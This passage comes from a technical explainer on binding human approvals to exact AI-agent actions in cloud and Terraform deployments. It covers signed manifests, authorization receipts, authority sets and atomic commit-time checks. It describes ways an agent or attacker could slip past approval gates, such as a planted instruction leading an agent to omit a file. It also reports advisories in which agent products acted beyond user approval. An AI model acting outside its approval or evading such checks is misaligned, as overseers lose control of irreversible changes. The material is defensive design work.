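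If the agent also replaces the digest, step 1 fails because the signature belongs to the old digest. To pass both steps, the agent would need a new signature, which it can't create without the private key. The executor would also refuse the manifest if someone had moved its expiry by a minute or removed a precondition. If the agent instead leaves the manifest alone and attaches a command that targets the other server, step 6 ignores the command.

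Binding does not help if the agent picks the wrong server before the approval. The manifest then contains the wrong identifier, and if the approver overlooks the mistake, all seven steps can succeed.

### Airlock, an early prototype

*Airlock*, by the GitHub user sneg55, is an open-source implementation of this sequence. It looks for idle servers and databases on Alibaba Cloud and, after a person approves, can stop a server, delete a server or stop a database. Its four components have different powers. The agent has a read-only cloud credential and submits proposals. A person reviews them in a web application, which requires typed confirmation for high-risk actions. The checkpoint has the signing key and signs a proposal only after that approval. The executor has the write credential and can request only those three operations.

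Airlock splits the manifest into the agent's proposal and a signed envelope. The proposal contains the account, region, resource, action, precondition and supporting evidence. The checkpoint canonicalises the proposal with JCS, computes its digest and puts the digest in the envelope with the account, audience, key identifier, nonce and expiry. The executor then follows the seven steps above in order. The checkpoint and executor share one canonicaliser, so they are unlikely to compute different digests for the same proposal.

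According to sneg55, the project's tests confirm that the executor performs an approved action but refuses to repeat it or to act on a changed target. The tests run without a cloud account, so they cover the approval logic but not its behaviour against Alibaba's live service. They also show little about how the gate handles a language model's mistakes, because by default a fixed rule decides which machines are idle, and no model is used unless the user adds Alibaba's Qwen.

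Airlock is an early prototype, and sneg55 lists its main limits. It supports only Alibaba Cloud. All reviewers share one access token, so Airlock can show that someone with the token approved a deletion but not who. By default, the signing key is a file on the local disk, and anything that can read the file can sign approvals. sneg55 recommends a key management service for production use. Airlock stores approval records in SQLite, a single-file database, which makes it awkward to run several executors on different machines.

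Because the checkpoint signs on the reviewer's behalf, an Airlock signature proves only that the checkpoint registered an approval. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, put the key on the approver's phone instead. Their gateway canonicalises the agent's request, builds the approval screen from the canonical version and sends it to the phone, where a passkey signs the digest. The gateway then executes only the request it stored, so the agent cannot submit a second version. Pollishetty and Cargill modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, and proved under three stated assumptions that each approval covers one request and works only once. The proof covers only the protocol, so its implementation may still contain bugs.

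### Authorization Receipts

A company may later have to convince an auditor or an insurer that someone approved a change. Its own database is weak evidence, because the company could have edited it. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a record that outsiders can check for themselves. Iman Schrock, of the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted the proposal as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 12 is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF's page for this one, last updated that August, lists it as an individual document and shows no adoption by a working group. The draft is not a standard, though its cover gives "Standards Track" as its intended status.

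Like Airlock, the scheme separates the action from its approval. An Action Object describes the change and its parameters. For each approver, the system prepares an Authorization Context, which contains the digest of the Action Object, the approver's identifier, the applicable company policy, the audience, a nonce of at least 128 bits and a validity period. The approver signs the digest of this context, preferably with a key on a phone or security key that requires a fingerprint or PIN. The context also includes the policy's digest, so a signature given under one version of the policy does not satisfy a later version.

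The separation allows several people to approve one action, each with their own signature. But if two people must approve, someone could abuse this by combining Alice's signature from a failed attempt on Monday with Bob's from another failed attempt on Tuesday. Schrock prevents this by requiring a random value that is the same in every context of one attempt and differs between attempts. Whoever presents the signatures, including the agent, may not choose this value.

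Before execution, the verifier runs through eleven steps and returns one of three results: satisfied, refused, or undecided because something it needs, such as the current policy, is unavailable. An undecided result never counts as a pass. After the approval is used, the system produces a Trust Receipt, which adds a record of that use and evidence that a log contains the receipt.

A third-party auditor can check the receipt offline if it already has trustworthy copies of the log's public key and the approvers' keys. It recomputes the digests of the action and of each context, then checks every signature. It also confirms that enough different people approved, that the agent was not one of them, and that the signatures and the use fall within the validity period. Finally, it checks the receipt's entry in the log. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results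 in pairs until one digest remains, which the log's operator signs. The receipt includes the intermediate digests needed to get from its own entry to that final digest. In a log with 90,210 entries, the size in Schrock's example, this takes about 17 digests, so the auditor does not need the other entries.

Schrock states explicitly that a receipt does not show that the approver understood the action, that the action was lawful or safe, or that anyone carried it out. If an approver's key is revoked an hour after the approval, the receipt still passes the offline check, so anyone who needs the current status has to go online. The receipt is also only as reliable as the company directory that links each key to a person. An offline check cannot expose someone who steals a key and backdates a signature unless an independent witness recorded the order of events.

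*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for signatures in general and adds that more cryptography cannot prove that a person intended a specific effect. For the quiet server, the receipt would not show whether the approver had considered the payroll.

Schrock also narrowed the claim about single use. In the June version, Schrock described single use as global and claimed that an outsider could confirm offline that a human had approved an action "exactly once". No receipt can prove that, because another executor with its own nonce store might have accepted the same approval. The August version limits the claim to executors that share a store.

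The draft is more developed as a specification than as software. Schrock reports machine-checked proofs of its main rules, including that no agent can approve its own action, but the proofs do not cover the approvers' devices or the directory. The eleven-step check has one reference implementation and 27 generated test cases, all from the same project.

Schrock reserves the highest of three enforcement classes for systems that verify the approval themselves before acting. AWS checks credentials and policies, not manifests, so a company using this scheme for AWS would have to put its own executor between the agent and AWS. That puts the scheme in the middle class, which protects well against an agent's errors and prompt injection but not against someone who can change the executor's code.

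A few researchers replace the readable record with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype in which an agent proves that its planned request satisfies a policy while its private attributes stay hidden. Over 20 runs, creating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, both including program startup. A gateway still has to track used nonces, because the proof cannot, and a valid proof does not guarantee that the agent executes the same request. The benefit is small for writes to a company's own account, because the executor has to see the request anyway. The technique makes more sense when one company has to show another, without disclosing the details, that it followed a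 policy.

### Requiring a manifest before issuing a role

A signed manifest gives nobody any power over the server, because AWS does not recognise it. A role session does give that power, but AWS cannot tell whether the request matches what the approver saw. The manifest identifies the change and the role supplies the power to make it, so a company can make the broker demand a manifest before it issues a session:

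1. The executor sends the manifest, digest and signature to the broker.
2. The broker checks the signature, the digest, the audience and the expiry.
3. In one atomic operation, it links the manifest's digest and nonce to a single session. If it has already linked them, it does not create another session.
4. It builds a session policy from the manifest and calls `AssumeRole`, with the manifest's digest as the source identity.
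5. The executor receives the credentials, re-reads the server's state and sends one request.

The third step follows a rule in Schrock's draft that presenting the same approval twice must never produce two separately usable grants. A repeated request may return the existing grant, which helps if the first reply was lost. The executor must still make sure it uses the session for only one write.

AWS can enforce some of the manifest's fields itself, while the rest depend on the company's own components:

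| Manifest field | Who enforces it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Account, region, resource | AWS | The session policy allows one server |
| Action | AWS | The session policy allows one action |
| Expiry | AWS and the broker | The session policy has a time condition, and the broker rejects expired manifests |
| Exact parameter values | Executor, and AWS for some values | The executor builds the request from the manifest |
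| Precondition | Executor | It reads the live state before the write |
| Nonce | Broker and executor | They allow one session and one write |
| Audience, key identifier | Broker | It compares them with its own configuration |

This division limits the damage from a faulty executor. Airlock's executor keeps a permanent write credential in a configuration file, so a bug in the executor could affect any machine that the credential covers. With the broker, the executor has no write access between approvals. If it mixed up two servers after receiving a session, the session policy would block the change to the wrong server.

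When the digest is the source identity, an investigator can trace the termination in CloudTrail to its manifest and check who signed it. Every manifest has its own nonce, so two approvals of the same change have different digests, and an administrator can block one session without affecting the other.

AWS never receives the signature, so an attacker who controls the broker can obtain a session without a manifest. An attacker with the signing key can sign manifests that the broker will accept.

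## What must the manifest cover besides the command itself?

A few fields were enough to describe terminating the quiet server, because one request to AWS terminates one server. But many companies make changes through deployment tools, and the command they approve may reveal almost nothing about its effects. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of a file called `deploy.yml` that contains the command `terraform apply`, which creates whatever cloud resources a set of other files describes. A reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, and the gate records its path and SHA-256 digest. Before the deployment runs, someone edits one of the other files, `terraform/modules/iam/main.tf`, so that a role can also write to a file store. The gate recomputes the digest of `deploy.yml`, finds that it matches, and lets the deployment create permissions that nobody approved.

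The approval is genuine and the approved file is intact. Whoever made the edit needed only the right to change that one other file.

### Infrastructure as code

HashiCorp's Terraform is a tool for infrastructure as code. Engineers describe the resources they want in text files, called a configuration. Terraform compares the configuration with what exists and works out what to create, change or delete. To get rid of the quiet server, an agent would remove its description from the configuration and ask to run `terraform apply`. The agent would ask to run the same command to add a server or delete a database.

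Terraform also keeps a record of the resources it manages, called a state file, and sends requests to each cloud through a plugin called a provider. A module is a directory of configuration files that other configurations can reuse, and variables supply values such as the name of the environment. Most teams keep their configuration in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Each commit is a snapshot of every file.

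### Approving a command, a commit or a saved plan

Approving only the command restricts the resulting changes the least. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform creates a new plan each time someone runs `terraform apply` without a saved one. It normally prompts for confirmation before applying the plan, but the `-auto-approve` option skips this step. Approving that command therefore means approving whatever plan Terraform produces from the files and the cloud account when the command runs.

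Approving a commit determines the contents of every file in the repository, provided the executor runs exactly that commit. Hossen points out that some deployment jobs fetch a branch by name after approval, so they run whatever commit the branch points to by then. Even an exact commit does not determine the changes. The configuration in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* creates a server from the most recent Ubuntu image, so the same commit may install a different image next week. A commit also does not show what Terraform will delete, because that depends on which resources already exist.

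A saved Terraform plan lists the changes themselves. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` works out the changes and saves them without making them, `terraform show tfplan` displays them, and `terraform apply tfplan` carries them out. The plan in HashiCorp's example contains the identifier of one particular Ubuntu image and gives, for each resource, the action Terraform will take and the settings before and after the change. A plan can also show effects that aren't visible in the edited line. Later in the example, a new value for one variable forces Terraform to delete a resource and create a replacement. For the quiet server, the plan should contain one deletion, and an approver who finds two can reject it.

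The gate has to act before the apply command because Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for approval. The manifest can contain the SHA-256 digest of the plan file, and the executor can refuse any file with a different digest. The plan doesn't need to be canonicalised because the signer and the executor use identical bytes.

The digest matters more for a plan with many changes than for a single termination, because the session policy gives less protection. A plan with thirty changes needs a session that allows all thirty, and the session policy can't check every detail of those changes, such as a role's new permissions.

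### What a saved plan fixes and what it leaves open

A plan file contains a full copy of the configuration, the state and the ordinary variables, according to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*. Terraform won't apply the plan if anyone has since upgraded Terraform or a provider, or if someone tries to supply new values for those variables. Each version of the state also has a serial number, and Terraform rejects a plan as stale if its serial number differs from the latest state's, according to a reply in kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. This check compares two of Terraform's own records, so it can miss a change that someone made directly in AWS.

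Applying one plan makes every other plan for the same state stale. HashiCorp therefore recommends only one plan awaiting approval at a time, so agents working on the same state have to queue.

Several things can still vary after the approval:

- **Values that Terraform learns during the run.** The plan marks these "known after apply". Many are harmless, such as the identifier AWS will give a new server. But HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* explains that Terraform may also postpone a lookup until the apply step, for example if the lookup depends on a resource that the plan changes. If Terraform postponed the search for the newest Ubuntu image, the approver would not know which image the server will run.
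- **Ephemeral variables.** Terraform keeps these out of the plan file, mainly to protect secrets, and needs them again at the apply step. In another forum thread, suzuki-shunsuke, in *How can we change provider settings during terraform apply with plan files?*, showed that the second value can differ from the first. The AWS provider accepts such a variable as its region, so a run could use a region other than the one in which Terraform made the plan.
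- **Generated secrets.** HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform* describes random passwords that Terraform generates once for the plan and again for the apply step. An approver can accept the rule for creating the password but not the password itself.
- **Credentials.** Terraform does not store them in the plan if they come from environment variables, and HashiCorp warns that it cannot detect whether the credentials for planning and applying reach the same account. This matters for approval gates, which typically plan with a read-only credential and apply with a temporary writer session. The executor should check that both belong to the account in the manifest.
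- **Local files.** A plan can refer to data files by their path on disk. If it uploads a program to the cloud, for example, the plan may contain only the path of the program's archive. HashiCorp recommends saving the whole working directory after planning and restoring it at the same path before applying. The manifest should include a digest of that saved directory too.

A gate can find the unknown values automatically because Terraform can output the plan as JSON with these values marked. It could allow a server's future identifier but reject a plan with an unknown image or unknown permissions.

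Plan files also need protection because they store variables in plain text, even those the configuration marks as sensitive. The manifest should therefore contain the file's digest, and the file should stay in restricted storage. The approver must review the same plan that the executor will apply. HashiCorp's hosted service can produce speculative plans, which are previews that nobody can apply. If the infrastructure changes after such a preview, the later run may include changes the approver never saw.

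### Authority sets

A saved plan works only for Terraform and similar tools, and it works only once, so it cannot support a standing approval, which lets an agent repeat a deployment for weeks without a new decision. For these cases, Hossen proposes binding the approval to all the repository files that determine what the run does.

Hossen calls the file that the approver reviews the entrypoint. For a repository in state R and a task t, the authority set A(R, t) consists of the entrypoint and every other repository file that the configuration directs the run to read, such as scripts, modules, templates and policy settings. A particular run may read fewer. If an approval binds the set of files S, then it is

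- sound when S ⊇ A(R, t), so that no file the run reads can change unnoticed
- exact when S = A(R, t), so that edits to unrelated files do not void it either.

An approval has authority-set integrity when it is sound. Some tools, such as Terraform, load every configuration file in a directory, so an attacker could add a new file without changing the approved ones. A sound approval must therefore also bind the list of files in each such directory.

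Hossen compares four kinds of binding. He calls one of them a manifest, but it is a list of files and their digests, so the table uses "listed digests".

| Binding | What the approval records | Sound if | Exact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single file | The path and digest of the entrypoint | The run reads no other repository file | The run reads no other repository file |
| File set | One digest over a set of paths and their contents | The set includes every file the run reads | The set includes nothing else |
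| Listed digests | The digest of a list, which gives a digest for each file | The list includes every file the run reads | The list includes nothing else |
| Whole commit | The commit's identifier | The executor runs that commit | The run reads every file in the repository |

Approvals in agent tools have mostly bound less than a full set of files. According to Hossen, the agent program OpenClaw responded to a security flaw in March 2026 by requiring that an approval to run a script bind exactly one local script file, which leaves out any files the script reads. Standing approvals in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code match the text of a command and bind no file contents.

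### How often the other files change

To find out how much a single-file binding misses, Hossen studied 20 public repositories in which the entrypoint depends on other files. Their authority sets contain 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. He examined up to 500 commits from each repository, 5,251 in total.

Of these commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of them (54.6%), the entrypoint stayed the same, so a check of its digest would have missed the change. The 95% interval is wide, from 35.6% to 70.6%, because commits from the same repository tend to resemble each other, which makes the sample closer to 20 independent observations than to 542. One repository that deploys with Terraform accounts for 130 of the 296 missed commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

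How often the entrypoint stayed the same depended heavily on the type of deployment. Where a workflow installs software in a chosen environment, the entrypoint was unchanged in 145 of 184 relevant commits, because people edit settings and templates far more often than the workflow that uses them. Where a script generates the workflow files, the entrypoint was unchanged in only 1 of 24, because the script and its output change together.

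These figures don't measure how often approvals go wrong. Hossen deliberately picked repositories whose entrypoints depend on other files, and he counted every edit, even those that changed only a comment. He also covered long stretches of each repository's history, whereas an approval that expires after five minutes will rarely coincide with a colleague's edit. But an agent can edit a file itself within those five minutes, and a standing approval may last through dozens of edits.

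When an approved policy file relies on a settings file, changing one line of the settings can remove an approval requirement. In a local copy of one repository, Hossen changed the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero in the settings file, leaving the policy file unchanged. A check of the policy file alone accepted the edit, while a check of both files rejected it.

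### Coding agents as authors of the file list

The agent is an obvious candidate to decide which files belong in the set, because it has already read the repository. In June 2026, Hossen tested Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, running each agent eight times on each of four tasks. The instructions explained how to compute a digest over several files but left the choice of files to the agent. He discarded two runs in which the agent had looked at an old reference list, leaving 62.

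The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 runs, and in 59 runs the record covered every file that Hossen's audit identified in the workspace. Only 24 records matched the audited set exactly. Most of the others included extra files, often a whole directory. For one of the tasks, including the whole directory is arguably correct because the deployment tool Helm loads all of it. Counting those records as exact raises the total to 40.

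The most worrying result came from the Terraform task, where 16 runs with identical starting files and instructions produced five different sets of files. Codex chose the same 43 files every time, but Claude Code chose four different sets in eight runs, and two of its records included none of the 42 Terraform files. Those two records each had a correct digest of the five files they did include, so a gate relying on either would accept any later change to the Terraform configuration.

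Asking the agents to report when one file was not enough did not help, because they reported this in 15 of the 16 runs that depended on only one file, as well as in 44 of the 48 that depended on several.

Hossen ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, and stronger models would probably choose more consistently. Even so, a gate could not detect an incomplete set of records from its digest alone. People find the task hard too. Of the 30 candidate sets Hossen drew up, he left only 8 unchanged after checking them and excluded 7 because he could not complete them.

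### Where the gate should get the list

The gate should compute the digest itself from the copy of the files that the executor will run. This removes calculation errors and prevents the agent from submitting a digest of different files. The executor must then run that same copy. If it fetches the files again after the check, someone can change them in between.

The list of files is harder to check. An agent following a planted instruction could omit the one file that an attacker intends to edit, and the digest of the remaining files would still be correct. Hossen suggests taking the list from one of three sources that the gate can verify. The deployment tool may record its own inputs, as Terraform does in a saved plan. The repository may contain a human-reviewed list, which the approval must also bind. Or the gate can apply a simple rule, such as including everything under `terraform/`. In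 two of Hossen's three multi-file test cases, one necessary file was outside the main directories, so someone would have to add it to the rule by name.

The agent's own list is still useful for comparison. If it includes a file that the rule leaves out, a person can check whether the rule is incomplete.

### Inputs from outside the repository

Authority sets cover only files in the repository, but a Terraform run also depends on software, settings and cloud resources elsewhere. A commit and a saved plan fix different parts of this:

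| Input | Does a commit fix it? | Does a saved plan fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider plugins | Yes, if it contains the lock file | Yes |
| Modules from elsewhere | Only if the configuration names an exact version | Yes, in its copy of the configuration |
| Ordinary variables | Only values stored in the repository | Yes |
| Ephemeral variables and credentials | No | No |
| Cloud state | No | It records the state at planning time but cannot keep it from changing |

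The lock file records the exact version of each provider, along with checksums of its package. Terraform reuses that version in later runs and rejects a package that matches none of the checksums. HashiCorp's *Dependency Lock File* describes this as trust on first use, so the lock file detects a later substitution but does not show that the first download was safe. Running `terraform init -upgrade` replaces the recorded versions with newer ones. If the manifest includes the lock file's digest, the gate can reject a run whose lock file has been changed this way.

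The lock file does not cover modules. If a configuration accepts a range of versions, a fresh installation takes the newest version in that range, which may have been released after the approval. HashiCorp's *module block reference* explains that the configuration can specify a branch, a tag or a commit hash for a module in a Git repository, and that Terraform otherwise uses the default branch. Branches change often and a repository's owner can move a tag, but a full commit hash identifies the exact content. A company can also copy the module into its own repository, where the approved commit covers it. *tofulock*, an experimental tool by the GitHub user Conalh, adds the missing record for modules.

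Until recently, a reviewer could see in the configuration where each module came from. Terraform 1.15, released on 29 April according to InfoQ's *Terraform 1.15 Closes Gap to OpenTofu on Dynamic Sources and Deprecation* (2026), lets a variable determine a module's source and version. Version 1.17 extended this to provider requirements, according to Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A gate that builds its list by searching the files for module addresses now also needs the values of those variables.

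Variables can also send an approved change to the wrong environment. Staging and production often share one configuration but have separate states, and the environment variable `TF_WORKSPACE` can select between them. HashiCorp warns that people easily forget they have set it. The approved commit and command would be the same for either environment, so the manifest also has to identify which one is meant.

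Companies cannot examine every outside input with equal care. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes matching the checks to the power an input receives. He scores each input from 0 to 3 on its power, how precisely the company has identified it, how well the company controls its download, and how quickly the company can withdraw it. Each of the last three scores should be at least as high as the power score. A provider with credentials for a production account scores 3 for power, so it needs a pinned version with a verified origin, a controlled download route and a fast way to withdraw it. Software fetched from a branch would fail because it scores 0 for identification. The framework is conceptual, and Brandes does not measure whether companies that follow it have fewer incidents.

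### Binding too little or too much

A wider binding catches more changes but also voids more approvals. Over Hossen's 5,251 commits, a standing approval bound to the entrypoint would have needed renewal 246 times and missed 296 relevant changes. An approval bound to the authority set would have needed renewal 542 times, about once every ten commits, and missed no relevant changes. An approval bound to a whole commit would have ended at every new commit, even one that corrected a typo in the documentation.

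The average covers repositories with very different rates. In the repositories with policy rules, only 20 of 1,034 commits affected the authority set, so a complete binding would rarely require a new approval. In those where workflows call other actions in the same repository, 131 of 277 commits did, so a standing approval would lapse at almost every second commit and save little work.

For a single Terraform change, a company can afford to bind nearly everything, because the executor needs the files only once. In addition to the audience, key identifier, nonce and expiry, the manifest could contain:

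```json
{
  "account": "111122223333",
  "environment": "production",
  "action": "terraform-apply-saved-plan",
  "commit": "4be19c…",
  "plan_sha256": "c03a77…",
  "workdir_sha256": "71fd02…",
  "runtime_variables": {"region": "eu-west-1"}
}
```

In the manifest, the digest of the Terraform plan fixes which changes will be made, and the digest of the working directory covers the lock file, the downloaded plugins and any other file that Terraform reads during the run. The commit lets a reviewer trace the plan to its source. If the gate creates the plan from that commit, the reviewer does not have to trust the agent's claim that the two match. A colleague's later edit to the repository does not affect the approval, because the executor never fetches the newer files.

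A standing approval has to remain valid when some files in the repository change, so the company must decide which files can change without a new approval. Starting with a directory rule that covers too many files is safer, because an unneeded file causes unnecessary approval requests, while a missing file can change without any warning. The company can then exclude files that keep voiding approvals, such as notes and tests, after checking that the deployment tool does not load them.

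## What happens if something changes between approval and execution?

Even a manifest that covers every file describes the cloud account as it was when the approver looked at it. Suppose that at 14:00 the approver agrees to terminate the quiet server. At 14:02, a colleague who needs more capacity adds the server to a load balancer, and it starts receiving customers' requests. At 14:03, the executor receives the manifest. The signature is valid, the digest matches and the approval has two minutes left, but terminating the server would now cut off customers. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a program checks a fact and acts on it after it has stopped being true.

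A failure of this kind disrupted AWS in October 2025, with no AI agent involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of a program keep the internet addresses of the database service DynamoDB up to date by applying a series of plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. One copy passed this check but then ran into unusual delays, while another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and a clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB's address in the Northern Virginia region pointing to nothing. DynamoDB's errors lasted almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted more than fourteen.

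An approval gate lengthens the time between the agent's reading and the write, because a person may take minutes or hours to decide. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) proposes merging a tool that checks and a tool that acts into one, so that no model reasoning happens in between. A gate cannot do this because the approver has to decide between the reading and the write, so it has to check again just before the write.

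### What can change after an approval

In the load-balancer example, the target changed. The manifest's precondition catches this if it mentions load balancers.

The approver may also withdraw the approval even if the server hasn't changed, perhaps after learning about the payroll. The signature remains valid after a withdrawal, so the executor has to check with the approval service that the approval still stands. The seven steps for verifying a manifest do not include this check, and a short expiry only limits how long a withdrawn approval remains usable.

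Finally, the request may no longer match what the approver accepted, because the agent or an attacker altered it. The digest exposes that.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which a product acted outside the user's approval. In five, something changed after the approval, such as a script being rewritten or a policy becoming stricter, and the product still relied on the old approval. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered the action, for example because the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments. The vendors have fixed all seventeen, mostly by checking one more fact at execution. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that such failures happen in real products but not how often.

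### Commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro proposed a single rule for all these cases in July 2026 and revised it in November. The rule, commit-time authorisation, uses "commit" in its database sense, the moment at which a change becomes permanent, and not for a snapshot in a repository. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must support the exact change. A justification J has five parts:

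| Part | Requirement | For the quiet server |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (g) | It is live and covers exactly this change | The approver has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premises (P) | The facts behind the approval still hold | The server runs, and no load balancer sends it traffic |
| Dependencies (O) | Everything that had to finish first has finished | The backup of its disk is complete |
| Binding (b) | The request equals the approved change | The account, region, server and action all match |
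| Eligibility (e) | The request arrives by a path that is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

A policy may leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility if a type of change doesn't need them, but it must always require a grant and a binding. In symbols, with x for the situation at the moment of the write (the actual state of the systems and the change requested):

Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(x, g) ∧ Current(x, P) ∧ Ready(x, O) ∧ Bound(x, b) ∧ Eligible(x, e)

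The last five terms are the rows of the table. Shape means that every required part is present exactly once. Trusted means that each part comes from a service entitled to vouch for it. Coherent means that all parts belong to the same justification. If C is the set of justifications that accompany a request, the system may carry it out when

CTA(x, C) = ∃ J ∈ C : Valid(x, J)

or, in words, when at least one justification in C is valid as a whole. If two people approved the termination separately and one of them withdraws, the other's approval is enough.

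### Two approvals for one ticket

Coherence is the least obvious requirement. Santos-Grueiro explains it with a support ticket whose version number rises by one with each edit. An approver allows a change to ticket 42 while it is at version 7 (approval 3). Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. An approver allows the same change for version 8 (approval 4) and later withdraws approval 4, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

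| | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it was for version 8 |

A careless check tests separately whether the change has a live approval and whether any record matches the ticket's current version. Here, approval 3 is live and the record issued for approval 4 matches the current version, so the check passes even though no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands. The rule requires a single justification in which every part is valid.

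When an approval service, a ticket service and a workflow system each sign a separate claim, claims from different justifications can get mixed up. To prevent this, each service signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. A manifest signed as a whole has the same protection, because one signature covers both the approval and its precondition. Santos-Grueiro found this problem only in purpose-built test cases, not in any of the seventeen advisories.

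### Checking and writing in one step

The executor in the server example could re-read the server's state at 14:03:00.000, find no load balancer, and send the termination 50 milliseconds later. A colleague's change could still happen during those 50 milliseconds. Closing the gap completely requires making the check and the write one atomic operation, so that nothing can happen between them. A database can do this with a conditional write, such as "mark this file as deleted if nobody uses it", which either happens in full or not at all.

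Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate works in two stages. It first collects the signed claims and picks a valid justification. The sink, the component that makes the change permanent, then checks the authority again in the same atomic step as the write. A test on three small systems tried each defence on twelve authorised and twelve unauthorised changes. No defence blocked an authorised change. Rechecking the resource just before the write let through nine of the unauthorised changes, including all three that lost their authority after the recheck. The atomic sinks stopped all twelve, with or without CommitGate in front, so the safety comes from the atomic check. CommitGate adds shared selection logic and clearer reasons for a refusal.

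Rechecking late, just before the write, removes most of the accidental risk even if the check and the write are not atomic. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested sixteen infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database. When they forced a change between the recheck and the write, 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of trials ended in an unsafe write. However, an attacker who can time a change may be able to make it between the check and the write.

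Zheng and colleagues also compared two kinds of final check. A version check compares version numbers and refuses the write if anyone has edited the resource, while a condition check tests the conditions that make the write safe. Among 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% and the condition check blocked none. The 80% reflects the mix of changes in the test, but any version check can block a safe write, because an edit such as adding a note to a server raises its version without making it less safe to terminate. Both checks stopped every unsafe write that the listed conditions covered.

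The condition check depends on a complete list of conditions, though. In five further tests, the danger came from something the conditions did not mention, such as a new reference to a file about to be deleted. The condition check let all five through, while the version check stopped three. For an irreversible write, the version check is usually the better choice, despite its extra refusals.

The version number should come from the system that served the read, not from the model. When the check used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number matched the version the resource had just reached, so the check passed.

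### A reservation between two services

An atomic write can check only what the sink knows. If one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the tickets, an approver can withdraw an approval while the ticket service is writing. Santos-Grueiro's answer is a reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a permission for one exact change, with the expected ticket version, an expiry and a nonce. The ticket service then uses up the reservation in the same step as its write. In 300 test runs, only this design refused in both of these situations:

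| What the system checks | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Write goes ahead | Write goes ahead |
| Ticket version only | Write goes ahead | Write goes ahead |
| Approval and ticket, one after the other | Refused | Write goes ahead |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

In these runs, the withdrawal always came before the approval service issued the reservation. A reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn. If the reservation lasts a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the write can happen at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issues it. By choosing τ, the company in effect chooses how long a withdrawn approval can remain usable.

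A reservation's time limit cannot be arbitrarily short. When sixteen workers shared one program, the program took about 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost no reservations with a 100-millisecond limit succeeded. When each worker had its own program, at least 95% succeeded. When all sixteen tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, whatever the limit, because the first write raised the ticket's version and invalidated the other fifteen reservations.

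### Cloud APIs without a conditional write

Some cloud services, such as DynamoDB, let a write request include a condition that must hold for the write to succeed. Azure's file storage can similarly refuse to create a file that already exists. AWS requests to stop or terminate a server can't include a condition or a version, although a stop request can specify options such as hibernation. According to AWS's *API StopInstances*, the `DryRun` option checks whether the caller has permission, not whether the server is still idle. The executor therefore can't check a server and terminate it in a single atomic step, so Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not apply. A company can still reduce the risk in several ways.

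The simplest safeguard is to re-read the state immediately before the write. AWS doesn't give servers version numbers, but the executor can compare the server's full description with the one recorded at approval. That description doesn't include load balancers, which belong to a different AWS service, so the executor has to query them separately.

The company can also have AWS do part of the check when it decides whether to allow the termination. On approval, the broker could give the server a tag containing the manifest's digest, and the session policy could allow termination only while the server has that tag. The approval service would remove the tag to withdraw approval, and anyone who puts the server back to work would also remove it. AWS does not guarantee that a tag change takes effect at once, so this shortens the period in which an outdated approval could still be used but does not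 eliminate it. The agent must not have permission to change tags.

Another option is a lock that everyone has to take before changing the server or its load balancer. Zheng and colleagues tried this when deleting a file that another program was about to reference. Without the lock, all 100 overlapping deletions left a broken reference, even when the deletion included a check for references. With the lock, none did. A lock only works if every writer uses it, and an engineer who changes the load balancer in the AWS console would bypass it.

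Where a mistake would do serious harm, the executor can start with a reversible step. It can stop the quiet server, wait until after the last day of the month, and terminate it only if nobody has missed it. AWS doesn't charge for a stopped server's compute time, but it still charges for its disks.

### How agents react when an approval lapses

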